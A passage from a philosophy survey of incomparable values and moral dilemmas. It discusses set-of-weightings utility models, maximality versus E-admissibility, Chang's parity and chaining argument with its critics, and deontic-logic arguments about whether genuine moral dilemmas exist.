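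London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, report that Levi later gave two sources for such conflict. An agent may lack the time to reconcile her values, or there may be no unique rate at which to trade them off. These roughly match Sen's two cases. London and Mohseni add that some ethical theories forbid the trade-off even where it is possible. Kantians, for instance, hold that treating people as having a price violates their dignity. The Kantian view may describe Eve's friend better than Raz's does, because she won't put a price on Eve however the options rank.

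London and Mohseni also argue that some apparent incommensurability disappears when agents refine their values. An arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other, until they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Similarly, one person might value "moving abroad" at the average of the ways it might go. Once she distinguishes those ways, she can choose a better one, so she can expect reflection to improve her options. They prove a general theorem of this kind and apply it to Levi's framework. The theorem gives her a reason to treat a new gap in her ranking as tentative, but it doesn't guarantee that the gap will close.

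### The set-of-weightings model

A single utility function, which assigns a number to every option, can't represent a gap in an agent's preferences, because any two numbers can be compared. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann showed that a utility function can still give X a higher number than Y whenever an agent with incomplete preferences prefers X to Y. But the function also ranks the options she leaves unranked, so nobody can tell from the numbers where her gaps are.

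Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), solved this by using a set of functions. If U is the agent's set, then

X ≿ Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in U.

The agent prefers X to Y if every function in the set gives X at least as high a number as Y and at least one gives X a higher number. She has a gap when one function puts X above Y and another puts Y above X. If the set contains only one function, her ranking is complete. They proved that an agent who satisfies the usual axioms for choices between gambles, apart from completeness, can be represented by such a set of functions.

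When options differ on a few known values, each function can represent one way of weighting them. Suppose a planner scores three plans for a single site on wildlife and housing. Plan A, a nature reserve, scores (10, 0). Plan B, a block of flats, scores (0, 10). Plan C, a few houses around a small pond, scores (4, 4). She accepts any weight w from 0.3 to 0.7 on wildlife and favours none of these weights over the others. A plan's total is w times its wildlife score plus (1 − w) times its housing score. The table also includes A+, a slightly better reserve that scores (10.5, 0).

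| Weight on wildlife | A | A+ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.15 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.25 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 7.35 | 3 | 4 |

B beats A when w is 0.3, and A beats B when w is 0.7, so the planner has a gap between them. She prefers A+ to A because it beats A on every weighting. But B still beats A+ when w is 0.3, so a gap remains between A+ and B. The reserve's wildlife score would have to rise to about 23.3 for the reserve to do at least as well as the flats on every acceptable weighting.

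The arithmetic resembles Elson's for Katie's holidays, but here nothing is indeterminate. The planner's lack of a preference between A and B follows from the rule for ≿, just as her preference for A+ over A does.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

Sen favours maximality, which lets the planner choose any option unless she prefers an available alternative to it. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, lets her choose an option only if it is best on at least one weighting in her set.

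When the choice is between A, B and C, both rules permit A and B, but only maximality permits C. Plan A beats C only when w is above 0.4, and plan B beats C only when w is below 0.6. The planner therefore prefers neither A nor B to C, so C is maximal. But the better of A and B scores at least 5 at every weight, while C always scores 4. C is therefore never best, and E-admissibility rules it out.

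The argument for ruling out C is that, on every weighting the planner accepts, some other plan is better than C. She can therefore tell, before resolving her conflict, that she would later judge C a mistake however she resolved it. She also has a better option in tossing a fair coin between A and B, which yields an average of 5 on every weighting, if gambles should be valued by their averages. A defender of maximality can accept this, because C is no longer maximal once the toss is a fourth option. The disagreement remains where she can't toss a coin or has good reason not to.

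In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi emphasises that we can't always evaluate a choice by comparing options two at a time. Suppose the compromise plan scored (6, 6) instead of (4, 4). The planner still couldn't rank it against A or B, so no rule based only on her pairwise preferences could treat the two compromises differently. Yet the (6, 6) plan comes out best whenever w is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the (4, 4) plan never does. It seems reasonable to build the (6, 6) plan but not the (4, 4) plan.

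Defenders of maximality can answer that the planner doesn't prefer A or B to C, so anyone who criticises her for choosing C can't name a plan she should have preferred. E-admissibility also makes whether C is permitted depend oddly on which other plans are available. The rule permits C when the only alternative is A, since C is best when w is below 0.4, and also when the only alternative is B, but it forbids C when all three are available, even though she prefers neither A nor B to C. Leeds also objected in 1990 that E-admissibility is sensitive to how the agent divides up the possible consequences; Levi responds in *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*.

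A cautious planner might choose C as a compromise. It never scores below 4, whereas A and B can each fall to 3. It is also at most 3 points behind the best plan, while A and B can each be 4 points behind. Caution of this kind makes most sense if one weighting is correct and she doesn't know which. But even then, if she assigned probabilities to the weightings and averaged them, she would get a single weight between 0.3 and 0.7. C isn't best at any of those weights, so to choose it she would need to value caution for its own sake.

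Which rule is better may depend on what the set of weightings represents. In the model of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, the set is a device for describing preferences, and different sets can describe the same preferences. For instance, the planner would have the same preferences among plans with only the weights 0.3 and 0.7 as with the whole range between them, but the (6, 6) compromise would never be best, because A or B scores 7 at each weight. If the set only describes preferences, it is hard to see why a plan should have to be best on one of its weightings, and maximality seems the natural rule. For Levi, the weightings are ways of evaluating options that the agent takes seriously as guides to action. He requires her to consider every intermediate weighting as well as the extremes, which is why his rule permits the (6, 6) compromise. An agent who regards each weighting as a possible guide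 has little reason to choose a plan that is not best on any of them.

Neither rule settles whether the planner should choose A or B. As London and Mohseni describe Levi's procedure, she may then apply second-order values, but only to the options that remain. For example, she might favour the reserve because a later council could still build on it but couldn't easily turn a block of flats back into a meadow. If these values don't settle the choice either, she may take whichever plan she likes, which critics regard as arbitrary.

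## The view that such options are on a par

The planner ranks neither the reserve nor the flats above the other, and she doesn't think they are equally good. Chang would say the two plans may still be comparable, because they may be "on a par", a fourth positive relation that Chang adds to "better than", "worse than" and "equally good".

Chang argues that the dispute over parity is about more than the meaning of "incomparable". If the word simply means that none of the three relations holds, parity is impossible by definition. But she imagines people who recognise only better and worse, and who therefore call two equally good things incomparable. We would think they had overlooked a way of comparing things, not just that they used the word differently. It is then a real question whether we have overlooked one too.

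### A difference that favours neither side

In *Hard Choices*, Chang explains parity by asking two things about the difference in value between options: whether it favours one of them, and whether it is zero. A bowl of lemon sorbet tastes better than a saucer of mud, so that difference is large and favours the sorbet. The difference between the sorbet and an equally tasty dessert is zero. Chang thinks the difference between the sorbet and a slice of apple pie favours neither but isn't zero, because a tart, cold pleasure is so unlike a sweet, warm one.

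| Relation | Which option the difference favours | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | A | More than zero |
| A is worse than B | B | More than zero |
| A and B are equally good | Neither | Zero |
| A and B are on a par | Neither | More than zero |

If two things are incomparable, there is no difference in value between them at all, not even a difference of zero.

Chang adds a test for parity, on which two options are on a par if they are very different in quality but "in the same neighborhood" of value overall. A decent bowl of sorbet is in the same neighbourhood as a generous slice of pie, but a thimbleful is simply worse. Her other example is a pair of student essays that both earn a B, one original but poorly developed and the other solid but unoriginal. She concedes that one B essay might still be better than the other, in which case, she says, we have drawn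 the neighbourhood too roughly. But then we have to know that neither essay is better before we can tell whether they share a neighbourhood, so the test is little help to someone who doubts that judgement.

If the pie is on a par with the sorbet, the sorbet is on a par with the pie, but nothing is on a par with itself. Parity also isn't transitive, since the sorbet may be on a par with both plain pie and pie with cream, although the cream makes the pie better. A surprising consequence is that if law is on a par with another career in every respect except that law pays more, law isn't necessarily the better career overall.

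Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects to an analogy Chang once used to make differences that favour neither option seem familiar. London is 345 air miles from Glasgow, and the distance favours neither city. Carlson points out that distance isn't something one city has more of than the other. If we compare the cities on something they do have to different degrees, such as how far north they lie, the difference favours Glasgow. Chang might reply that options on a par differ in the quality of their value, not its amount, but Carlson thinks this would make parity look very much like incomparability.

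He defines "on a par" using only "better than". X is *almost better* than Y if X isn't better than Y, but either everything better than X is better than Y or everything worse than Y is worse than X. Two options are on a par if neither is better and some third option is better than one of them and almost better than the other. (A third option also qualifies if it is worse than one of them and the other is almost better than it.) If we raise the clarinettist's salary in small steps, changing nothing else, and stop just before her career becomes better than the lawyer's, the resulting career is better than her original one. It is also almost better than the lawyer's, because the next raise would make it better. The two original careers therefore count as on a par.

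The definition makes parity less mysterious, but someone who recognises only three relations can agree that the careers satisfy it and still call them incomparable. Carlson relies on an argument by Chang to show that such pairs are comparable, and he expects a committed opponent to resist its first step.

### The chaining argument

Who was more creative, Mozart or Michelangelo? Suppose that neither was, and that a small improvement argument shows that they weren't equally creative either. Chang then asks us to imagine a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect that matters to creativity, and the same in every other respect. At the end of the line is Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. The argument works back up the line:

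1. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable.
2. Small differences, each in a single respect, connect Talentlessi to Michelangelo.
3. Between two things that are very different in value, a small difference in one respect can't turn comparability into incomparability.
4. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor next to Talentlessi, with the one after that, and eventually with Michelangelo.
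5. None of the three standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, so they must be comparable in some fourth way.

The third step, which Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, has obvious appeal. If a career in hang gliding and one in corporate law differ in value, it is hard to see how a tiny change to one of them could eliminate that difference.

Chang accepts that the principle has exceptions. If we cannot weigh one person's well-being against another's, one outcome is better than another only if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. An outcome that gives you 10 and me 9 is then incomparable with one that gives you 9 and me 10. Raising your share of the second outcome to 10 makes it better than the first. This small change in one respect turns incomparability into comparability, and reversing it makes the outcomes incomparable again. Chang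 therefore applies the principle only where we can balance the relevant respects against one another. She also excludes some series in which many small changes add up to something new. A lawyer whose salary climbs from $82,000 to $515,600 eventually joins the richest one per cent, and that status may itself matter to the comparison.

Boot (2008) challenges the first of these restrictions in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*. He scores careers on salary and working environment. Career A scores (10, 5), career B scores (5, 10) and a poor career, C, scores (1, 5). C is worse than B on both counts, so it is clearly worse overall. Now raise C's salary one step at a time. Once it passes 5, C pays better than B but still has the worse environment, so we have to weigh salary against environment to compare them. The two sides disagree about whether we can do that. The same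 problem seems to arise with Mozart, who presumably surpasses Talentlessi, but not Michelangelo, in every respect.

Chang might start from a career that already pays slightly more than B. Boot replies that if the extra pay is a few cents, we can ignore it and compare the careers on environment alone, so we still haven't traded pay against environment. As the steps continue, the difference in pay becomes too large to ignore. He also notes that only one choice is rationally permissible at the bottom of the series, while either is permissible at the top, and that several philosophers see this freedom to choose between unequal options as a sign of incomparability.

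Boot explains what might change along the series, but he doesn't identify a step at which comparability ends, and it would be odd if there were one. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, thinks this reveals the flaw in the chaining argument, which resembles the sorites fallacy: someone with £1 isn't rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with a million pounds isn't rich. Chang saw the risk that the chaining argument is a sorites, and relies on her argument that Mozart and Michelangelo aren't a borderline case of "more creative".

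Elson replies that the vagueness may be somewhere else. Perhaps Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart, and Talentlessi definitely comparable with him, but there is a vague boundary between the sculptors who are comparable with Mozart and those who aren't. Then the principle would seem true for the same reason that "one more pound never makes a person rich" seems true. If "comparable with Mozart" is vague, Elson concludes, the argument is most plausibly a sorites. If it is precise, the argument begs the question or has no force against an opponent, who can simply say that one small step crosses the boundary. (A zone of incomparability with a vague edge is what Broome's collapsing principle forbids, so Elson's diagnosis is available only to those who, like him, reject that principle.)

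Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, also suspects that the principle begs the question, and adds that it severely limits the room for incomparability. It does so because almost anything excellent is better than a sufficiently bad example of its rival. If small steps connect the bad example to a good one, the principle makes the good one comparable with the excellent thing too, whatever the two things are.

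Parity is still possible after these objections, but the argument meant to establish it gives it little support. Someone who thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable in creativity can explain why they may still seem close, since both are far more creative than Talentlessi.

### Rough and imprecise equality

Before Chang, Griffin and Parfit also looked for a positive relation in these cases. They proposed that the novelist and the first poet in Parfit's literary prize might be "roughly equal". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this relation, neither candidate is worse than the other, yet a third candidate can be better than one of them without being better than the other. They were not using the phrase in its everyday sense, that two things differ only slightly or that the choice between them hardly matters. Parfit later called the relation imprecise equality.

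In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang distinguishes parity from imprecise comparability by splitting the usual picture of value into two claims. The first is that there are only three basic relations, and the second is that whenever we can speak of how much better one thing is than another, units can measure the difference. The second claim is implausible, because achieving a lifetime's goal adds far more to a life than a gourmet meal does, but nobody believes that it adds exactly 6.4 times as much. Parfit rejects the second claim but, as Chang reads him, keeps the first and holds that each of the three relations can be precise or imprecise. Chang rejects both claims.

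She also argues that Parfit should adopt her view, because imprecise equality isn't a form of equality. If two things are equally good, whatever is better than one is better than the other, and imprecisely equal things lack this feature. That seems right, though a follower of Parfit could answer that the word "imprecisely" is meant to cancel that implication. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call a relation that both of them accept, and according to the encyclopedia's entry, Parfit's notion is too elusive to say exactly how it differs from parity. Chang now suspects that Griffin had some kind of indeterminacy in mind, which would put his view closer to Elson's than to hers.

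### When either preference is permissible

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz develops an idea of Joshua Gert's by analysing value in terms of the attitudes that reason requires or permits. X is better than Y if reason requires us to prefer X, and the two are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either one. This account explains parity without appealing to differences that favour neither side. It allows one musician to prefer the law and another to prefer the orchestra without either being mistaken.

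The account fits the small improvement argument well. Everyone must prefer the clarinettist's career with ten extra dollars to the same career without them. But someone who may prefer law to the original musical career may also prefer law to the improved one, so the improvement doesn't make music better than law.

The analysis also yields far more than four relations. Someone who considers X and Y can prefer X, prefer Y, be indifferent, or have a gap. Each attitude is either permissible or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or 15 without the one in which no attitude is permissible. Three are the standard relations, in which only a preference for X, only a preference for Y, or only indifference is permissible. In a fourth, only a gap is permissible, which is a natural way to understand incomparability. Four more count as parity because both preferences are permissible. They differ in whether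 indifference, a gap, both, or neither is also permissible. The other seven are stranger. In one, for example, we may prefer X or be indifferent, but may not prefer Y. Rabinowicz regards the 15 only as logical possibilities, and allows that further constraints on preference may rule some out.

Rabinowicz thus gives up the claim that there are only three positive relations of value but keeps the three ordinary relations of preference. Johan Gustafsson objects that Chang's chaining argument for parity applies to preference as well. Suppose a listener prefers Mozart's work to Talentlessi's. If a small improvement in one respect can't leave her with no comparative attitude, she must have some such attitude to Mozart and Michelangelo, even if she prefers neither and isn't indifferent. Chang would welcome this fourth attitude, because she denies that preference and indifference exhaust the attitudes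 we can take to a choice. Rabinowicz needn't accept it, because the objection has force only for people who find the chaining argument convincing, and his definition of parity doesn't depend on that argument.

Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz have since used the same model to argue that commensurability comes in degrees. Suppose that every weight the planner accepts is permissible and counts equally. The original reserve beats the flats on half of the weights, the slightly better reserve on about 53 per cent, and a reserve that scored 20 for wildlife on about 92 per cent. A small improvement then matters because it brings the reserve nearer to being better than the flats, even though the two plans remain incommensurable. The exact percentages depend on the assumption that every weight counts equally.

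### Committing and drifting

Someone who knows that two careers are on a par still doesn't know which to take. Chang matches each relation with a way of choosing. If one option is better, we should choose it. If they are equally good, we can pick either, for instance by tossing a coin. If they are incomparable, we can only "plump" for one, which she thinks is not an exercise of reason. She reads Sartre's student as plumping, since on Sartre's view no reasons exist before the student chooses. If they are on a par, we can do what she calls committing.

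In *Hard Choices*, she distinguishes two sources of reasons. *Given* reasons come from facts independent of the will, such as a career's salary or how interesting the work is. When these are on a par, a person can put her will behind some feature of one option and so create a *will-based* reason for it. Raz's musician, for example, might commit herself to a life of making music. The fact that the orchestra job would fill her days with music was already a given reason to take it. Her commitment makes that fact a will-based reason too, and she may then have most reason to join the orchestra. Someone else with the same two offers might commit to financial security and have most reason to practise law.

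Unlike a promise, a commitment of this kind doesn't need anyone else's acceptance. It doesn't bind her later either, because she can withdraw it as soon as she finds she can no longer stand behind it. She can also choose without committing at all. If she becomes a lawyer because that is the safest course or because it will please her parents, but puts her will behind neither consideration, she has drifted. Chang, who says law schools are full of drifters, counts drifting as rational too.

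Chang argues that we can create reasons by willing them, though she grants that the idea may seem strange. A reason for a career is something that counts in its favour, and it seems either to count or not, whatever the chooser wills. Another worry is that if willing were enough, people could justify whatever they already felt like doing. Chang replies that will-based reasons can settle a choice only when the given reasons are on a par, so nobody can will herself a reason that would justify murder. She also argues that without this power we would only discover reasons and obey them, which would make us slaves to them. Her final argument is that committing yourself to another person seems to give you new reasons to build a life together. To commit at all, she says, you must presuppose that you can create such reasons, much as someone who stipulates a meaning for a word presupposes that the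 word can acquire it.

The limit deals with the case of the murderer. The appeal to freedom shows why we might want the power, but not that we have it. An activity can also presuppose its own success and still fail, as casting a spell does. Love is the best evidence for the power, though couples soon acquire ordinary reasons from their shared plans and from what each has led the other to expect. Chang accepts this, but thinks the commitment creates a reason before any of those exist. But if that reason disappears as soon as the musician stops willing it, it can't keep her in the orchestra when she would rather be a lawyer.

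If Chang is wrong about will-based reasons, parity may make no practical difference. Boot points out that whether two options are on a par or incomparable, we may choose either but can't treat the choice as a matter of indifference. Raz already lets the will decide between incomparable options. Chang objects that he counts the same thing twice, because if wanting a pear is a reason to choose it over a banana, it should have entered the comparison at the start. Boot replies that Chang's own solution relies on the will just as heavily. Chang can say that a commitment creates a reason that wasn't there to be counted, but only if commitments do create reasons. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang distinguishes three senses of "rationally permissible" and argues that parity has a practical role that neither the standard relations nor incomparability can fill.

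If the two careers are on a par, the musician is right to refuse to call either better and to deny that they are equally good. She would be wrong to say that they can't be compared. On Rabinowicz's analysis, she may also prefer one of them without claiming that everyone should. Chang would add that if she takes the orchestra's offer merely because it came first, she hasn't acted against reason, but she has passed up the chance to make music the career she has most reason to pursue.

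## The view that sometimes every option is wrong

On all the views so far, the musician may take at least one of the two careers, even if nobody can say which is better. Some philosophers think that in other cases, which they call genuine moral dilemmas, an agent will do something wrong whatever she does. Kant, Mill and the moral philosopher W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would rule out such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have challenged that assumption only in the last sixty years or so.

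### Conflicts in which one duty wins

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. The man ought to return what he borrowed, and he ought to protect people from harm. These duties conflict, but this is not a dilemma, because the duty to protect people clearly overrides the other, and he can return the weapon once his friend has recovered.

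Ross distinguished prima facie duties, which count in favour of an act, from what a person ought to do all things considered. Shyam Nair (2015), in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, gives the example of a woman who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and sees someone drowning on the way. Her promise still counts in favour of going to lunch, but all things considered she ought to save the swimmer. A genuine dilemma requires two conflicting all-things-considered duties.

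A fixed ranking of moral rules wouldn't prevent such cases. Ross pointed out that neither keeping promises nor preventing harm always comes first, since an important promise can outweigh a mild harm. Even if such a ranking existed, it couldn't resolve a conflict between two duties that come from the same rule, as Sophie's do.

Many painful choices don't meet the definition of a moral dilemma. Sometimes one duty prevails and the agent can't tell which. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) also excludes a choice among equally needy people when none of them has a particular claim on the agent's help, because failing to confer a benefit isn't always wrong. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets aside conflicts that agents bring on themselves, for example by making two promises they know they can't both keep. Opponents of dilemmas disagree about these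 self-imposed conflicts. Alan Donagan thought they can occur without revealing any deep flaw in moral theory, since things naturally go wrong when people break the rules. Thomas Hill replies that even a wrongdoer needs to know how to act rightly from now on.

### Two ways to derive a contradiction

Suppose Nora has promised to visit her father in one hospital and a friend in another this evening. The two promises are equally important. A flood then closes the only bridge between the hospitals, so she can keep either promise but not both.

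Let A be Nora's visit to her father and B her visit to her friend. OA means that she ought, all things considered, to do A. ◊A means that she can do A, □ means "it must be that, given the physical facts", and ¬ means "not". If Nora is in a dilemma, then OA, OB and ¬◊(A ∧ B) are all true. This isn't yet a contradiction, because the contradictory of OA is ¬OA, which nobody has claimed. Critics need further principles to derive a contradiction.

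One argument uses the principle of deontic consistency, on which no act is both obligatory and forbidden (OA → ¬O¬A). It also uses an inheritance principle, □(A → B) → (OA → OB). By this principle, if Nora ought to do one thing and can't do it without doing a second, she ought to do the second too.

| Line | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | Nora ought to visit her father. | Assumption |
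| 2 | OB | She ought to visit her friend. | Assumption |
| 3 | ¬◊(A ∧ B) | She can't visit both. | Assumption |
| 4 | □(B → ¬A) | If she visits her friend, she must miss her father. | Line 3 |
| 5 | OB → O¬A | If she ought to visit her friend, she ought to miss her father. | Line 4 and inheritance |
| 6 | O¬A | She ought to miss her father. | Lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | ¬O¬A | It is false that she ought to miss her father. | Line 1 and deontic consistency |

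Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. Deontic consistency is hard to reject because it follows from two principles that seem true by definition: an obligatory act is permissible, and an act is permissible if and only if it isn't forbidden.

The other argument uses "ought implies can" (OA → ◊A) and the agglomeration principle that anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both: (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B).

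| Line | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | Nora ought to visit her father. | Assumption |
| 2 | OB | She ought to visit her friend. | Assumption |
| 3 | ¬◊(A ∧ B) | She can't visit both. | Assumption |
| 4 | O(A ∧ B) | She ought to visit both. | Lines 1 and 2 and agglomeration |
| 5 | ¬O(A ∧ B) | It is false that she ought to visit both. | Line 3 and "ought implies can" |

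Opponents such as Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman treat the principles as conceptual truths and conclude that dilemmas are impossible. Most of the debate has been about agglomeration and "ought implies can", but deontic consistency and inheritance are more plausible as conceptual truths. In *Moral conflict and its structure*, Brink (1994) bases his scepticism about dilemmas on paradoxes that don't depend on agglomeration.

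### Which principle to give up

The logician E. J. Lemmon, in 1962, and later Roger Trigg took dilemmas to be counterexamples to "ought implies can". Their opponents deny that there are any dilemmas, so a defender of dilemmas needs a separate reason to doubt the principle. Debts may provide one. If a man borrows money due on Friday and gambles it away on Thursday, he can't repay it, but losing the money hardly seems to cancel his obligation. Someone who accepts the principle can answer that the man ought to have kept the money and now ought to make amends.

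Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who has argued at greatest length against the principle that "ought" implies "can", holds that "ought" merely suggests "can" in conversation. Telling someone that she ought to draw a square circle would be bad advice. Nair takes this as support for the principle, on the grounds that the advice is certain to be false. On Sinnott-Armstrong's view, the advice might be bad only because it is useless.

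Giving up "ought implies can" isn't enough, however. As Nair explains, agglomeration still implies that Nora ought to make both visits. Since she can't make both, she trivially can't make both without also robbing a bank. By inheritance, she ought to rob a bank, and by the same reasoning she ought to do everything else as well.

Bernard Williams kept "ought implies can" but rejected agglomeration. In his view, a person aware of such a conflict thinks that he ought to do each thing but not that he ought to do both, just as he can do each but can't do both. Bas van Fraassen, who developed an early logic for conflicting obligations, also rejected agglomeration.

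But we often need agglomeration in ordinary reasoning. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, borrows an example from John Horty. By law, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service. As a pacifist, he ought not to fight. We combine these obligations to conclude that he ought to perform alternative service. Beirlaen therefore proposes that obligations combine whenever the agent can fulfil them together, which covers Smith but not Nora. Boylan (2023), in *Putting oughts together*, defends a similar principle for the moral "ought", but only when the two obligations are consistent.

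Restricting agglomeration is not enough on its own. If Nora ought to visit her father, then by inheritance she ought to visit her father or hum the national anthem. She also ought to visit her friend. She can fulfil these last two obligations together by humming at her friend's bedside, so even restricted agglomeration allows us to combine them. But with the bridge closed, she can fulfil both only by humming, so by inheritance again she ought to hum the national anthem. To avoid this, inheritance must apply only to what follows from an obligation by logic, not to what follows from the state of the bridge. Beirlaen's version has that limit, which suits Williams's account of conflict because Williams held that the world, rather than logic, prevents people from fulfilling both duties.

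The same limit would block line 5 of the argument from deontic consistency, because it is logically possible for Nora to be both a good daughter and a good friend on the same evening. The Good Samaritan paradox is independent evidence against inheritance. You ought to help the man whom robbers have beaten. You can't help him unless robbers have beaten him, so by inheritance it ought to be the case that they did. This is a good reason to restrict inheritance, but perhaps not in the way Nora needs. An opponent could apply the principle only to acts still open to the agent, which would exclude the robbery but still allow line 5.

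McConnell notes that Lemmon and van Fraassen accept inheritance. Since they also accept dilemmas, they would have to give up deontic consistency, and Lemmon observed that a logic of obligation without that principle contains only truisms and paradoxes.

A better response is to ask what "obligatory" means. Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, distinguishes two senses. An act is *weakly* obligatory if no alternative to it is permissible. It is *strongly* obligatory if, in addition, the act itself is permissible. When at least one option is permissible, every weakly obligatory act is also strongly obligatory, so we rarely notice the difference. But if a club's rules absolutely forbid breaking promises and a member makes two promises that conflict, nothing she can do is permissible under the rules. Keeping each promise is then weakly but not strongly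 obligatory.

Two incompatible acts can't both be strongly obligatory, so in that sense the critics are right. In the weak sense, an obligatory act may be impermissible, and deontic consistency fails. This avoids the contradiction, but if nothing Nora can do is permissible, then going to the cinema is also weakly obligatory, since every alternative to it is wrong. Vallentyne suggests calling such acts only "quasi-obligatory". It is clearer to say that everything Nora can do is wrong, and no principle in either argument shows that this is incoherent unless we assume that something must be permissible.

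### Consistent rules that people cannot always obey

The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that moral rules can produce dilemmas without being inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. Nora's duties pass this test because the bridge stays open in some possible world. A rule to close a door and a rule to leave it open would fail the test if they applied to the same door at the same time.

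On Marcus's definition, someone can believe in dilemmas without holding contradictory principles, but the definition doesn't help anyone who is in a dilemma. A defence lawyer has a duty to keep her client's confidences and a duty to be candid with the court, which includes reporting a client who commits perjury. She could fulfil both duties in a world where clients never lied under oath, but her own client may lie.

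Kant, Mill and Ross probably wanted a moral theory to provide guidance as well as be consistent. A theory fails to guide when it generates a dilemma, because it recommends acts that the agent can't perform together. It also fails when it has a gap, in Hill's sense, because it then recommends nothing. Filling a gap would require a further principle, whereas a theory that generates a dilemma already has a principle for each side, and the agent would be better off if one took priority over the other.

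Holbo (2002), in *Moral Dilemmas and the Logic of Obligation*, compares dilemmas with checkmate. A chess player must always move out of check and must never move into it. In checkmate she can't obey both rules, yet nobody thinks the rules of chess are contradictory. Holbo also argues that arguments like Brink's rule out, by stipulation, the possibility of bad behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the principles of deontic logic are true of ideal worlds. In the actual world they are useful rules of thumb, because they encourage people in a conflict to look for a permissible option, though there may not be one.

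The comparison with chess shows that rules can clash without contradiction, which is enough for Holbo to answer a purely logical objection. It is less reassuring about morality, because checkmate ends the game and the losing player never has to make the impossible move, whereas Nora still has to spend the evening somewhere.

### What remains after the choice

The best-known positive argument for dilemmas appeals to how people feel afterwards. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs can't both be true has reason to drop one, but someone who discovers that she can't satisfy both of two desires may act on one and go on wanting the other. Williams thought duties resemble desires in this respect. A duty we don't act on may persist as guilt, regret or a need to make amends,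 which philosophers call moral residue.

This argument applies to Sartre's student, who will feel guilty about leaving his mother if he enlists and about not fighting if he stays. His guilt will be appropriate in either case. Since guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, he will do wrong whatever he does.

McConnell replies that the student's feeling might be regret. Regret is appropriate whenever something good is lost or something bad happens, even if nobody could have prevented it. Edmund Santurri describes an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg on the battlefield without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she acted wrongly. If the student's feeling is like hers, he may have done what he should. If we insist that it is guilt, and that guilt includes a justified belief that one has done wrong, we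 have assumed he is in a dilemma instead of proving it.

Nair points out that this reply depends on how we distinguish guilt from other painful feelings. If we could recognise guilt without first deciding whether the person did wrong, perhaps by the urge to confess and make amends, the argument wouldn't be circular. But then it is doubtful that only wrongdoers can appropriately feel guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver, Bill, who kills a seven-year-old boy when the boy's sled skids under his car. Bill wasn't speeding, had the right of way and couldn't have seen the boy. He is blameless, but he feels something very like guilt, and we would be disturbed if he calmly announced that he owed the parents no apology. So if guilt requires wrongdoing, defenders of the argument from residue have to show independently that the student did wrong. If it doesn't, they can't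 infer from his guilt that he did.

Apologies and compensation are also weak evidence that someone did wrong. Ross thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the promisee, even though breaking it wasn't wrong. Simon Blackburn describes a coach who rightly picks Agnes for a team over Belinda and then encourages Belinda and offers her tips. This is ordinary decency and doesn't imply that the coach wronged Belinda. Fives (2024) argues that even Williams needs a further step to explain why a person should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

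McConnell also uses people's behaviour to argue that there are no genuine dilemmas. Isabella, the nun in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, can save her brother from execution only by sleeping with the man who condemned him. She could reasonably ask for advice beforehand and wonder afterwards whether she had done the right thing. McConnell argues that if she were in a genuine dilemma, she would already know that she ought to take each option and that she would do wrong whichever she took.

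A believer in dilemmas can reply that Isabella doesn't know whether she is in one. McConnell anticipates this and answers that if agents must always treat a conflict as one they might resolve, nobody could ever identify a genuine dilemma, so the examples would no longer be convincing. He demands too much certainty. Isabella could have good reason to think both courses are wrong while still hoping that a wise friend will find something she has missed. She might also want to know which wrong is less serious, even after concluding that she can't avoid doing wrong.

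### A duty to save one or the other

The examples that most trouble opponents of dilemmas are symmetrical. In Sophie's case, a single principle supports saving each child, and a principle can't override itself. Zimmerman answers that Sophie's only duty is to save one child or the other, which philosophers call a disjunctive requirement. Brink likewise holds that in a conflict with no solution, the agent has two prima facie duties, but the only duty all things considered is to fulfil one or the other.

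This is often the natural thing to say, for example about a donor choosing among worthy charities. Nora might also do everything we can fairly expect of her by visiting one patient and telephoning the other.

Conee tried to show that morality always leaves a permissible option of this kind. Vallentyne sets out his argument in three premises:

1. In a dilemma, each of two incompatible acts is obligatory.
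2. If an act is obligatory, the agent can't satisfy the requirements of morality without performing it.
3. If she can't satisfy those requirements without performing an act, she performs it in every one of the morally best lives still open to her.

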